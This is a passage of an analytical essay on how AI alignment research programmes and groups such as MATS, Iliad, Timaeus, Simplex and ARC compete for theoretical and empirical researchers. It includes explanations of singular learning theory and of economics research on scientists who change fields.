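At least a third of the would-be theorists who passed the screening were also willing to be considered for empirical work, and so were nearly half of those who received offers. Both figures are minimums, and the true numbers are probably higher, because some applicants chose only policy, governance or computing infrastructure. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that the overlap grew between screening and offers.

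Choosing a second track takes an applicant very little effort, so it doesn't show that she could do both kinds of work equally well or that she was nearly indifferent between them. The totals also aren't broken down by whether a theoretical or an empirical mentor made each offer.

The overlap in track choices limits how many people the Empirical track could lose to theoretical work. Of the 107 people with offers who had chosen Empirical, between 17 and 36 (16% to 34%) had also chosen Theory. If a theoretical programme elsewhere had become more attractive, it might have drawn away some of these people, but probably far fewer than a third of the 107, since many who chose both would have clearly preferred experiments.

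MATS could also have replaced anyone it lost, because another 40 people who had chosen Empirical were on the waiting list. When a fellow leaves for a theoretical programme, the empirical side loses the difference in quality between that fellow and the next person on the list, which may be small. Across three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated their fellows, so selectors can't be confident that the last person they admit is better than the next person on the waiting list.

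Nobody seems to have published figures on people who applied to both MATS and Iliad. Even if all 40 applicants to Iliad's April Intensive had also applied to MATS, they would have made up less than 2% of MATS's 2,203 summer applicants. Iliad has since added three more groups of fellows, all starting before the end of the year, citing the number and quality of its applicants (Iliad, 2026). MATS's autumn fellowship runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026, and an Iliad fellowship runs from 7 September to 4 December, so nobody can do both in full.

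### Why the overlap is larger among senior people

A newcomer usually brings one developed skill, like the number theorist who cannot code or the engineer with no taste for proof.

Screening may exaggerate this separation. MATS has used CodeSignal, a timed programming test, to help select fellows. In three cohorts, test scores predicted who got in but barely correlated with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Some mathematicians who failed the test might therefore have done well enough as experimenters. The evidence is indirect because only admitted fellows received ratings. If nearly all of them had passed the test comfortably, their ratings couldn't show how much programming ability matters among applicants with lower scores.

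Researchers become harder to classify as they gain experience. yams and colleagues observed that abilities tend to converge, and expected that experienced Iterators would often do well in roles designed for Connectors. Someone who has run 20 experiments has had to decide many times which question is worth asking next. Kidd argues that Iterators make these decisions from early on. As a doctoral student in physics, he came up with his own hypotheses and tested them within established theories, which he counts as an Iterator's work.

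The 2025 interviews support the same conclusion. MATS concluded that "research taste", the ability to find promising directions, scope projects well and set priorities, was perhaps the most important skill that candidates lacked, and the hardest to teach. Someone with research taste is useful to both theoretical and experimental groups if they know enough of the technical material.

Stronger applicants also seem to have more options. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?*, part of the same unsigned analysis of MATS, found a correlation of 0.43 between applicants' scores and the number of mentors' projects they applied for. But the score mostly measures suitability for empirical work, and many of those projects were empirical. A strong engineer who applied to 20 experimental projects would raise the correlation without being useful to a theorist.

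Convergence probably applies best to people who have spent years within alignment, where theorists and experimenters read each other's work. A professor who has spent 20 years on cryptography may be very senior and still not know how to run an evaluation.

The overlap among senior people matters most for supervision, and a small model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that each supervisor can look after $k$ juniors, and that $s_T$ supervisors can guide only theory, $s_E$ only experiments, and $s_B$ either. If $J_T$ juniors do theory, the largest number who can do experiments is

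$$J_E = k(s_E + s_B) - \max(0,\; J_T - k s_T).$$

If two supervisors take only theorists, five take only experimenters, three take either, and each has four juniors, the first eight theorists take no places from experimenters, who can still fill 32. Each theorist after the eighth takes a place from an experimenter, until each side has 20. This is a real loss to the experimental side only if it has enough good candidates to fill all 32 places.

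### Competition for supervisors

The 2025 study identifies a shortage of senior people who can supervise others as a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each supervisor can guide only so many juniors before quality falls, even if the organisation has money to hire more. Organisations respond by hiring people who need very little supervision. They also rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, since a bad hire would waste a supervisor's limited time. The exceptions were some large organisations that could have supervised more people but couldn't get internal permission to hire them.

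The toy model's results depend heavily on $s_B$, the number of supervisors who can guide both theoretical and empirical work, and some evidence suggests that this number is substantial. When PIBBSS announced a research residency in applied mathematics with Iliad, it promised mentors with a record of connecting deep mathematics with empirical machine learning. These mentors could presumably have supervised experiments instead.

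Kidd asked Shlegeris, a leading Connector, how to produce more people like him, and Shlegeris suggested a course of reading in game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Yet according to Kidd, Shlegeris's own group at MATS mostly trains Iterators, so some of the time he could spend developing other conceptual researchers goes to experimenters.

Conceptual researchers may also need more of a supervisor's time. yams and colleagues found that Connectors develop mainly through long conversations with a variety of experts and produce little meanwhile, while an inexperienced Iterator can contribute to a large experimental project early on. If a supervisor could guide four experimenters but only two conceptual researchers, each conceptual researcher would take the place of two experimenters.

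But much supervision is specialised. One empirical mentor described by MATS gives fellows a list of concrete projects, meets them weekly, and expects strong machine-learning engineering skills. A mentor in agent foundations might be unable to take over from this mentor, who might in turn be unable to check a proof. At the large AI companies, building safety measures into products takes senior software engineering skills that usually come from years in industry, so a theorist could hardly supervise that work. The 2025 study doesn't report separately on supervisors of theory, so it doesn't show how large the shared group is.

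According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people offered to mentor in that summer's programme and 57 did so. Kidd told Haimes that 275 applied for a later summer and that MATS had to reject about 80% of them. He estimated that at least 100 of those rejected had met its quality bar, and said he had passed their names to other programmes. The 80% figure is evidently rough, because MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors, or 36% of 275.

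Kidd nevertheless calls mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety. The two claims are compatible if guiding a fellow for three months is much easier than supervising an employee for years, since many people may then be able and willing to mentor fellows without having enough experience to supervise employees. But if 100 good mentors were available, a theorist who took one mentor's time at MATS did not necessarily deprive an experimenter of supervision.

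### Competition for places and offices

Theorists and experimenters compete more visibly for places within a single programme. According to Kidd, MATS accepted roughly the top 10% of would-be mentors, rejected the bottom 40%, and chose among the rest by considering ratings from earlier fellows and whether the whole group covered a wide enough range of research. Choosing a theorist from that middle group to broaden the range means leaving out someone else, quite likely an experimenter.

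The shortage of fellowship places may have been greater in theory than in empirical work. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 75 applicants who had chosen Theory, and 39 of them ended up on the waiting list, compared with 40 of the 147 ranked applicants who had chosen Empirical. One possible reason is that theoretical mentors wanted to take more people than they had room for. But applicants could choose several tracks, so some of the 39 may have been waiting for an empirical mentor.

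Programmes can also grow. MATS planned for 120 fellows in summer 2026, up from 98 the previous summer, and Iliad's places were additional to these. A new theoretical programme with its own places competes with MATS for applicants and perhaps mentors, but doesn't reduce the number of fellows MATS can admit.

Office space is a smaller constraint than the supply of supervisors, because a programme can usually rent more desks within months, whereas a junior researcher may take years to become good enough to supervise anyone. Iliad says that future courses might take up to 30 people if enough promising candidates apply and its office has room. Its London programmes use the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which Kidd lists among the shared offices where researchers pick up unpublished knowledge. Theorists and experimenters can use the same desks there, and both MATS and Iliad are running programmes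 in London and Berkeley in autumn 2026. Neither is reported to have lost space to the other, and Iliad held its August course at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley.

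## Researchers who do both

A hybrid researcher produces both theory and experiments and uses each to direct the other. Someone who proves a theorem about debate and then builds an unrelated evaluation has both skills but isn't a hybrid researcher, because neither result changed what she did next.

A team can do hybrid work without a hybrid researcher. If a theorist derives a prediction, a colleague tests it, and the theorist changes the theory in response, the team has completed the cycle that a hybrid researcher would complete alone. A theorist who only cites other people's experiments is doing theoretical work, even if an experimental paper supports each of her assumptions.

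These differences matter for recruitment. A hybrid researcher can do either job, so she belongs to the talent pool that theoretical and empirical work share. The two colleagues may come from separate pools, such as a number theorist who can't code and an engineer who doesn't enjoy proofs. A theorist who cites experiments doesn't take anyone away from empirical work.

### The local learning coefficient

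Timaeus, a nonprofit founded in October 2023, does unusually mathematical hybrid work. It studies neural networks using singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry. Roughly, a model is singular if different settings of its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) can produce exactly the same behaviour, as they can in neural networks.

Some trained networks tolerate large changes to their weights, and others get worse after almost any change. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this. Let $L(w)$ be the network's loss (its average error) with weights $w$, and let $w^*$ be the trained weights, at a local minimum of the loss. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. Then

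$$\lambda(w^*) = -\lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \log_2 \frac{V(\epsilon/2)}{V(\epsilon)}.$$

The LLC is the number of extra bits it takes to specify weights whose loss is twice as close to the minimum. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. The weights with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so halving $\epsilon$ halves the area, and the LLC is 1. If the loss is only $w_1^2$, the second weight doesn't matter. The weights with loss below $\epsilon$ then form a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, and the LLC is 1/2. A model with $d$ weights that all affect the loss as in the first example has an LLC of $d/2$, and redundancy lowers it.

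Watanabe proved that the LLC affects which solution a Bayesian learner prefers. For two solutions $A$ and $B$ and a dataset of $n$ examples,

$$\log \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx n\,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A) \log n.$$

If both solutions fit the data equally well, only the second term is left, and the odds in favour of $A$ are about $n^{\lambda_B - \lambda_A}$. With 200,000 examples, a solution whose LLC is lower by 1 is favoured by roughly 200,000 to 1.

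Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC with a random walk. They start from the trained weights and take many small steps, each of which combines an ordinary downhill training step with random noise. A penalty pulls the weights back if they stray too far. The estimate is

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta \left( \mathbb{E}[L_n(w)] - L_n(w^*) \right),$$

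where $L_n$ is the loss on the data, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the walk, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss restrains the walk. If the loss barely rises as the weights wander, the LLC is low. In the simple bowl-shaped case, each weight that matters adds 1/2 to the estimate and each irrelevant weight adds nothing, which agrees with the definition.

### From theorem to retrained networks

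In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used Watanabe's result to choose which of two algorithms a network would learn. They trained small transformers to classify strings of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, so two rules fit it perfectly: "Nested", which checks the order, and "Equal-Count", which only counts. Equal-Count misclassifies the omitted strings, so testing a network on them shows which rule it learned.

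Both rules have zero training loss, so the theory implies that the one with the lower LLC should win. The LLC depends on the data, however. Wang and Murfet therefore asked which training examples would raise the LLC of one rule more than the other's. They call the sensitivity of a solution's LLC to extra weight on example $x$ its susceptibility, $\chi_x$, and estimate it from the same kind of random walk, without retraining anything. To favour Nested, the best small change in the weight of each example is then roughly proportional to

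$$\chi_x^{\text{Equal-Count}} - \chi_x^{\text{Nested}}.$$

This formula relies on a linear approximation and the simplifying assumption that the two sets of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities on 1,024 examples in 30 networks from an earlier study. Strings that were correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end were "hard" for Nested, meaning they raised its LLC. Strings whose counts were nearly equal tended to be hard for Equal-Count. The researchers generated thousands more of each kind, built two new datasets, and trained 100 networks on each.

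| Training data | Predicted effect on LLCs | Measured effect on LLCs | Mean accuracy on the left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nested's rises | Nested's rises, Equal-Count's barely changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Equal-Count's rises | Both fall, Nested's much further | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, as predicted and by the predicted mechanism. With the "almost equal" strings, more networks learned Nested, as Wang and Murfet had hoped, but this happened because the strings made the data easier for Nested, not harder for Equal-Count as they had intended.

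Both predictions looked successful from the final accuracies alone, but Wang and Murfet also measured the LLCs and found a possible fault in the theory. They suggest that the linear approximation may have failed because it describes tiny changes to the data, and theirs were not tiny. Consistent with this, they removed about 18% of the original examples for the dataset where the mechanism held and about a third for the one where it didn't, though two datasets are too few to settle the matter. *Patterning* doesn't revise the theory, but a theorist who wanted to do so would now know to work out when the approximation breaks down.

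Watanabe's theorem is about Bayesian learners, while real networks learn by gradient descent, and more experiments of this kind can't close that gap in the theory. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects.

In the same paper, Wang and Murfet controlled the growth of an "induction circuit" in a language model with 3 million parameters. This circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever followed it. When the researchers gave zero weight to the relevant parts of the training text, the circuit barely formed, and when they gave those parts extra weight, it formed sooner. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

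### Checking the measurements on larger models

When Timaeus began, its researchers didn't know whether they could estimate the theory's main quantities at scale, as they recalled in a report on the group's first four months. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tried this on Pythia, a family of open language models, with up to 6.9 billion weights. They proved that the learning coefficient determines how compactly a certain ideal code can describe a dataset. From this they argued, less formally, that a network with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. If $n_q$ is the smallest number of levels to which someone can round each of the $d$ weights without raising the loss by more than $\epsilon$, then approximately

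$$\log_2 n_q = \frac{\lambda}{d} \log_2 \frac{1}{\epsilon}.$$

At many points during each model's training, Urdshals and colleagues rounded its weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimated LLCs generally needed more rounding levels to keep the loss increase within that limit. After the researchers left out some checkpoints, a straight line fitted the relationship with an $R^2$ of at least 0.98.

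This is weaker support for the theory than it looks. Under the formula, the *logarithm* of $n_q$ should rise linearly with the LLC, but the researchers fitted the line to $n_q$ itself. Over a narrow range, the two relationships can be hard to tell apart. Both $n_q$ and the LLC also rise during training, so they would be correlated even if neither had much to do with the other. The estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, for models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. Taken literally, the formula would then allow less than a thousandth of a bit per weight, so the experiment could at best test the shape of the relationship.

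Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on $\beta$ when in principle they shouldn't, and that the theorems justifying the random walk don't cover all neural networks. Theorists have started to work on both problems. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, responded to the odd dependence on $\beta$ by analysing what the estimator measures if the network effectively sees a truncated version of the data, with $\beta$ roughly controlling the resolution.

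Exact answers would also help, because researchers could check the random walk against them. Mathematicians have found exact learning coefficients for some models, including deep linear networks, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that works for any polynomial in two variables. A language model is far more complicated than these cases, but an algebraist can supply experimenters with such results without training a network.

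### Who does the work at Timaeus

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* came from a team with separate specialists in theory and experiments and a leader who worked on both. Urdshals, at Timaeus, led the experiments, and Lau, at UK AISI, developed the theory. Daniel Murfet led the project and contributed to the analysis, theory and writing. Two other colleagues helped with implementation and infrastructure. Each estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a single H200, a high-end graphics processor, and the team needed many estimates.

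Murfet is a mathematician who specialised in algebraic geometry and mathematical logic. Timaeus began with four people and had eight by early 2025. By spring 2026 it had about 20, whose backgrounds included algebraic geometry, Bayesian statistics, information theory and statistical physics.

Timaeus's hiring notice from that spring describes three kinds of research scientist. Experimentalists need strong programming skills and enough theory to follow the direction of the research. Theorists need to prove theorems and connect them to empirical predictions, but programming is only a plus. Computational statisticians improve the random walks that all the measurements depend on. Timaeus adds that many of its best candidates probably won't fit neatly into one profile.

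A group can combine theoretical and empirical work without every member doing both. Each specialist needs to understand the other kind of work well enough to exchange questions with the people who do it, which is much easier than being able to do their jobs.

### Belief states at Simplex

Simplex, which had two full-time staff in McAleese's count, also begins with mathematics and tests it on transformers. Its founders, Paul Riechers and Adam Shai, come from theoretical physics and neuroscience.

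In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from a process with hidden states. To predict the next symbols as well as possible, an observer must track the probability of each hidden state and update these probabilities after every symbol. With three hidden states, each set of probabilities is a point in a triangle. For one process, the theory of computational mechanics implies that the points an observer could reach form a particular fractal.

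The researchers then found this fractal inside a trained network by fitting a linear map from the network's internal activity to the probabilities an ideal observer would hold. In another process, some sets of probabilities lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network distinguished between these sets too, although it was trained only to predict the next symbol.

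This experiment needed someone who could derive the fractal in advance, because without the theory nobody would have had a reason to look for it in a network's activations. However, the data came from simple artificial processes whose hidden states the researchers knew exactly, and nobody has such a description for ordinary text.

### Proof and experiment at ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is closer to pure theory than Timaeus, but it also checks its ideas with computer experiments. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has come back as executive director, says ARC plans to find mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do, use them to predict how a network will behave in new situations, and then train networks to behave better.

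A "mechanistic estimate" is a prediction deduced from a network's structure rather than measured by running the network. Suppose a simple network replaces negative inputs with zero, and its inputs follow a standard bell curve. A mathematician can deduce that its average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the network on 100 random inputs typically gives an error of about 0.06, and using 10,000 inputs reduces the typical error to about 0.006. ARC hopes to do something similar for networks that nobody can analyse by hand. It conjectures that as compute grows, mechanistic estimates will improve in accuracy faster than the best empirical method.

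ARC therefore learns from experiments whether its estimates are any good. ARC researcher Mike Winer, who has a background in statistical physics, studies how mechanistic estimates can beat black-box techniques in toy settings, according to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*. A third-party summary, 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, mentions preliminary progress on random networks and trained two-layer networks, both much simpler than a frontier language model.

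Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. He considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding these explanations for neural networks will be tractable. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will discover this within 6 to 12 months. Because bad experimental results could end the programme that quickly, it counts as both theoretical and empirical work, even if most of its staff are theorists.

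According to its hiring page, ARC mainly looks for a strong theoretical background, for example in mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with empirical machine learning helps but is not required. Most researchers first visit for about ten weeks so that both sides can judge the fit. ARC can also hire someone directly into a permanent post, but the requirements are much higher.

Some of ARC's existing staff have broader experience. Jacob Hilton, its vice-president of research, has a doctorate in set theory and previously did empirical work at OpenAI. MATS also lists Victor Lecomte, whose doctoral research was in computational complexity, and Wilson Wu, who has worked on singular learning theory. Christiano does not give a compute budget or a more recent headcount than McAleese's figure of four, but he expects rapid growth and is recruiting an engineer to automate more of the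 research and secure access to models and compute.

ARC would therefore hire theorists whom most experimental teams would turn down, so it probably doesn't draw most of its recruits away from empirical work. But it also employs people who could have stayed in empirical work, such as Hilton.

### Do hybrids ease competition?

Researchers who do both theoretical and empirical work don't necessarily ease the competition for people, because they must divide their time. One who splits her year equally supplies half a researcher-year to each kind of work. If a theoretical group and an empirical group each need someone full-time, she can't fill both posts.

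Researchers who do both make it easier to shift effort between theory and experiments. When they get stuck on a proof, they can run experiments for a month, whereas a pure theorist would probably keep working on the proof. They can also create jobs for people outside the pool that theoretical and empirical teams compete for. A mathematician who can't program is of little use to an ordinary experimental team, but at Timaeus their theorems can guide experiments that other people run.

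The opposite view is that researchers who do both intensify the competition, because they are the scarcest people and their experiments take time away from theory. They probably are scarce, especially at a high standard. In the earlier example, where the two skills had a correlation of 0.5, 19% of the people in the top tenth for at least one skill were in the top tenth for both. With a cutoff at the top hundredth instead, the share falls to about 7%.

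When a researcher can do both theory and experiments, whether her time on experiments is a real loss depends on who could replace her. Suppose a year of her work is worth 10 in theory or 8 in experiments, while the best available substitutes would be worth 3 in theory and 7 in experiments. If she does the theory and a substitute runs the experiments, the total is 17. If they swap, it is 11, so having her run experiments that a good engineer could run would be a serious waste.

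But these values depend on each other. Wang and Murfet learned from measuring their networks that the linear approximation might have failed. Without that measurement, months of further theory based on the approximation could have been worth much less. A researcher who does both should protect the time she spends choosing experiments and interpreting surprising results. Routine runs are easier to hand over, increasingly to software. Timaeus says that AI assistants already play a central role in both its calculations and its experiments, and that checking and supervising their work is now the main bottleneck.

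The competition is probably sharpest for people who can lead both kinds of work, a group that overlaps with the Connectors whom employers expect to need more. Researchers from Timaeus and UK AISI have founded a new nonprofit, Resolution (at first called Sequent), which acknowledges that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is holding the field back and that its own recruitment may make this worse. Resolution doesn't currently plan to train early-career researchers who need substantial mentoring, so in the short run it will mostly recruit researchers whom other groups also want.

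### Can a team of specialists replace a hybrid?

A specialist is usually better at her own subject than a hybrid, but she has to spend time explaining things to colleagues. The earlier toy model, in which output is $R = t \times e$, gives a rough idea of when this is worthwhile. Compare two hybrids, who each spend half their time on theory and half on experiments, with one theorist and one experimenter. Suppose each hybrid is a fraction $a$ as productive as a specialist at either task, and each specialist loses a fraction $c$ of her time to communication. The hybrids produce $a^2$ and the specialists produce $(1-c)^2$, so the specialists do better if

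$$1 - c > a.$$

If the hybrids are 80% as productive, the specialists win unless communication takes more than a fifth of their time.

Timaeus advertises two to three hours of scheduled meetings a week, or 5% to 8% of a 40-hour week. Its researchers also spend time on detailed research logs, informal conversations and learning each other's vocabulary. If specialists lost only the meeting time to coordination, hybrids would have to be more than 92% as good as them at both jobs to get more done, which few people are. The other time lowers that threshold, but nobody seems to have measured the total in an alignment group.

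Delays between exchanges of ideas can matter more than the hours involved. Resolution's founders argue that if separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will get very few cycles. Three years would allow six, while two specialists who met every week would have about 150 chances to correct each other. The founders therefore want people with different expertise in the same building. They were explaining why their new organisation should be large, so they had an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

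Specialists can also miss errors when they pass work between them. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, different people led the theory and the experiments, and the fitted line didn't match the formula. The division of labour may not have caused this, and one researcher doing both could easily have made the same mistake. But this kind of mistake goes unnoticed if each specialist assumes the other has checked that the theory and the experiments match.

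On the other hand, separate people may be better at catching each other's mistakes. Resolution describes theory and experiment as two filters for false progress. If each misses 30% of bad ideas and their misses are independent, only 9% get past both. A researcher who does both may build the same misunderstanding of a concept into her proof and her experiment, in which case the second filter removes much less.

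A team of specialists can therefore replace a hybrid for most of the daily work, provided that they talk often and someone can judge whether the experiment really tests the theorem. That person doesn't have to write the code or find the proof. Murfet appears to have had roughly this role in the compression project, connecting the work of several specialists. If one such person can lead four or five hybrid projects, the field needs far fewer hybrids than projects, but a leader who leaves will be very hard to replace.

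## Moving from one kind of work to the other

A group that is short of experimenters or theorists can try to retrain its own staff instead of hiring. Whether this works depends on how much time, output and standing researchers lose by switching. Theoretical and empirical teams compete for researchers throughout their careers if these losses are small, but mainly for newcomers who have not yet specialised if they are large.

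### What a researcher loses by moving

A theorist who takes up experiments has to learn engineering. An experimenter who takes up theory has to learn enough mathematics to see which proof techniques apply, and then learn those techniques. Both produce less while they are learning.

Suppose a researcher produces work worth $q_0$ a year now and would produce work worth $q_1$ a year in the other kind of research, after $\tau$ years of learning in which she produces nothing. If she has $H$ years of useful work ahead of her, moving pays off when $q_1 (H - \tau) > q_0 H$, or

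$$\frac{\tau}{H} < 1 - \frac{q_0}{q_1}.$$

If she would be 25% more productive after the move, the right side is 0.2. A year of learning is then worthwhile only if she has more than five years left, and six months only if she has more than two and a half. A biologist of 35 can expect to work for another 30 years, so she has time for a slow change. Alignment researchers who think that superintelligence may be only a few years away, as Resolution's founders do, expect to have much less time to make up for the work they miss while learning.

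A researcher who moves can also lose her reputation. FQxI's *Risky Business* (2026) says that scientists' livelihoods depend largely on what their peers think of them, and that even forgiving peers prefer a paper to a story about a risk that didn't work out. A complexity theorist whose proofs are famous among other complexity theorists may be unknown to the people who hire for an evaluation team. Since alignment organisations rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues, losing contacts could hurt her nearly as much as lacking technique.

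The loss of judgement when researchers switch is harder to see. A theorist who has worked on one problem for ten years knows which definitions have failed and why, and much of that knowledge is unpublished. An experienced experimenter knows which surprising results usually turn out to be mistakes. Neither can quickly pass this knowledge on to a successor.

Because of these costs, a small improvement in one kind of job attracts fewer established researchers than newcomers. The physicist in the earlier example preferred her experimental post by $10,000 a year, so a $15,000 raise in the theory post made it better for her by only $5,000 a year. If the move had cost her the equivalent of $40,000, she would have needed eight years to recover it. She would probably have stayed, while a new graduate with the same preferences would have chosen theory.

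### Paying scientists to change topic

Nobody seems to have measured switching costs in alignment research, but economists have measured them in other sciences. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also runs targeted competitions that each set aside roughly $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) describes using these competitions to estimate what it takes to make a scientist change direction.

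Myers measured how similar each competition's subject was to each scientist's earlier publications, and looked at who applied. A scientist who ignores money for an unfamiliar subject, but applies for a similar sum when the subject is familiar, shows how much funding she would want before changing subjects. Myers estimated that scientists would have to expect about $4 million in funding to accept a 30% change in their research, which is more than NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

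Money had some effect on who applied, but similarity to a scientist's past work had far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile for similarity raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, which Myers described as qualitatively small, would take an extra $1 million a year, a fourfold increase in funds.

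Myers also studied what happened to the winners, by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Those who won published more, and their papers were closer to the subject NIH had chosen, but both effects faded after four to five years. If a funder pays experimenters to do theory, many of them may return to experiments when the grant ends.

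These sums don't translate directly into salaries, because a biomedical grant pays for a laboratory's staff and equipment and a theorist has no laboratory. Myers's estimate is also based on what scientists are willing to do, so it reflects their preferences as well as any loss of ability. Still, it is far above the average Alignment Project grant of about £450,000 (£27 million over 60 projects). Grants of that size are probably better at attracting people whose research is already close to alignment than at persuading established scientists to change direction.

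Targeted funding may still be worthwhile when switching costs are high. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, finds that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He also notes that hardly any major funders pay scientists simply to change focus, without expecting papers straight away. Alignment fellowships such as MATS come closer to this, although they mostly serve people early in their careers.

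### What happens to the work of those who move

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, examined millions of papers and patents to see how people's work fares after they change direction. For papers, they measured the size of a "pivot" by how little the journals an author cited in a new paper overlapped with those the author had cited before. They found that impact falls steadily as pivots get larger, a pattern they call the pivot penalty.

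A researcher may pivot because her old line of work was failing, in which case her next papers might have done badly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at unexpected shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, and still found a penalty. An anonymous evaluator of *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2025), an earlier title of the same work, praises its data and breadth but raises other possible explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The evaluator also questions measuring distance by journals instead of fields, and thinks the benefits of pivoting get too little attention.

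Measuring a researcher's move by the journals she cites is partly an advantage for alignment, because a theorist who turns to experiments will start citing machine-learning conferences instead of mathematics journals. The measure would detect her change of method even if her subject stayed the same, but it can't distinguish a change of method from a change of subject. A low citation count may also be a poor guide to whether her work made any AI system safer.

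### Mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

In the study closest to alignment theory, a sudden wave of competitors pushed mathematicians out of their fields. After 1992, over 1,000 mathematicians, about a tenth of the Soviet total, left the former Soviet Union, and around a third of them settled in the United States. Because the émigrés were unusually strong in certain fields, such as differential equations, *Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) could compare American mathematicians who suddenly had many new competitors with others who had few.

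Borjas and Doran used records of 711,497 papers by 78,684 American mathematicians, and called the ten fields with the largest share of Soviet papers "Soviet-style". Before the Soviet émigrés came, Americans who started out in one of those fields wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers outside them. By 2005 this share had reached about half. After controlling for each mathematician's habits and experience, they estimate that the arrivals raised the probability of working outside the Soviet-style fields by about 12 percentage points.

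In their model, a mathematician leaves a field only if competition there would hurt her more than moving would. They measured part of the burden of moving as the time between one paper and the next. Before 1992, a mathematician who stayed within the Soviet-style fields took 0.8 years on average to publish her next paper, and one who moved out of them took 1.1. For mathematicians working outside those fields, staying out took 1.0 years and moving in took 1.2. The extra two to four months is a short delay, but these averages include people returning to a field they already knew. A mathematician from a Soviet-style field who was publishing outside those fields for the first time took 2.3 years, which rose to 5.1 after the émigrés arrived.

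Borjas and Doran attribute much of this rise to congestion, since many people were trying to enter the same fields at once. It may also reflect a change in who was moving, because people before 1992 changed fields mostly by choice, while some later left because their old field had become crowded. Mathematicians moving in the opposite direction also waited longer after 1992, 3.4 years instead of 2.2, so the émigrés can't account for the whole increase. With controls for individuals and years, the extra delay for those leaving Soviet-style fields is about one year.

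The most productive mathematicians mostly stayed in their fields. At around the 99th percentile of output, the émigrés' arrival had almost no effect on the chance of leaving. Borjas and Doran think this is because the best people gained most from the émigrés' ideas. Moving was apparently not harder for them, since the added delay was smaller for high-ability mathematicians who did move. Other mathematicians could suffer setbacks even if they stayed. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, the same two economists found that Americans whose research overlapped with the émigrés' became less productive, and more often moved to lower-quality institutions or stopped publishing.

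If AI systems that prove theorems lead many mathematicians to look for new subjects, some could move into alignment theory in a similar wave. Existing theorists would face more competition for a few jobs, and some might turn to experiments. But a field with a few dozen people probably has more to gain from new ideas than American mathematics did, so the newcomers could just as easily make existing theorists more productive.

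### Changing topic and changing method

Myers and Borjas and Doran studied changes of topic, while a move between theory and experiments is a change of method. An American who left differential equations for another field still proved theorems for a living. An alignment theorist can do the reverse, by keeping the same question and starting to run experiments on it. The two kinds of move affect different parts of the switching cost:

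| What the researcher loses | New topic, same method | Same topic, new method |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Some | Most |
| Contacts and reputation | Many, if few people follow both topics | Fewer, if theorists and experimenters read each other |
| Judgement about which questions matter | Most | Little |
| Judgement about which results to trust | Little | Most |

The figures from other sciences could therefore be too high or too low for alignment. They are probably too low for a number theorist who leaves a university to test language models, because that move changes both topic and method. They may be too high for someone at Timaeus who already attends the same meetings as the experimenters and only needs to learn their tools.

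The direction of the move probably matters as well. Retraining as an Iterator can take six months or more, by yams and colleagues' estimate, while Altair gave himself up to six years in theory. These estimates have different endpoints, since Altair was counting the time to a substantial body of results, and a junior experimenter can be employable before producing one. But there is reason to think learning theory is slower, because mistakes can take longer to notice. A beginner whose program crashes knows within minutes that something is wrong, whereas a definition can be useless for years before anyone notices, and a beginner may need an experienced theorist to point it out.

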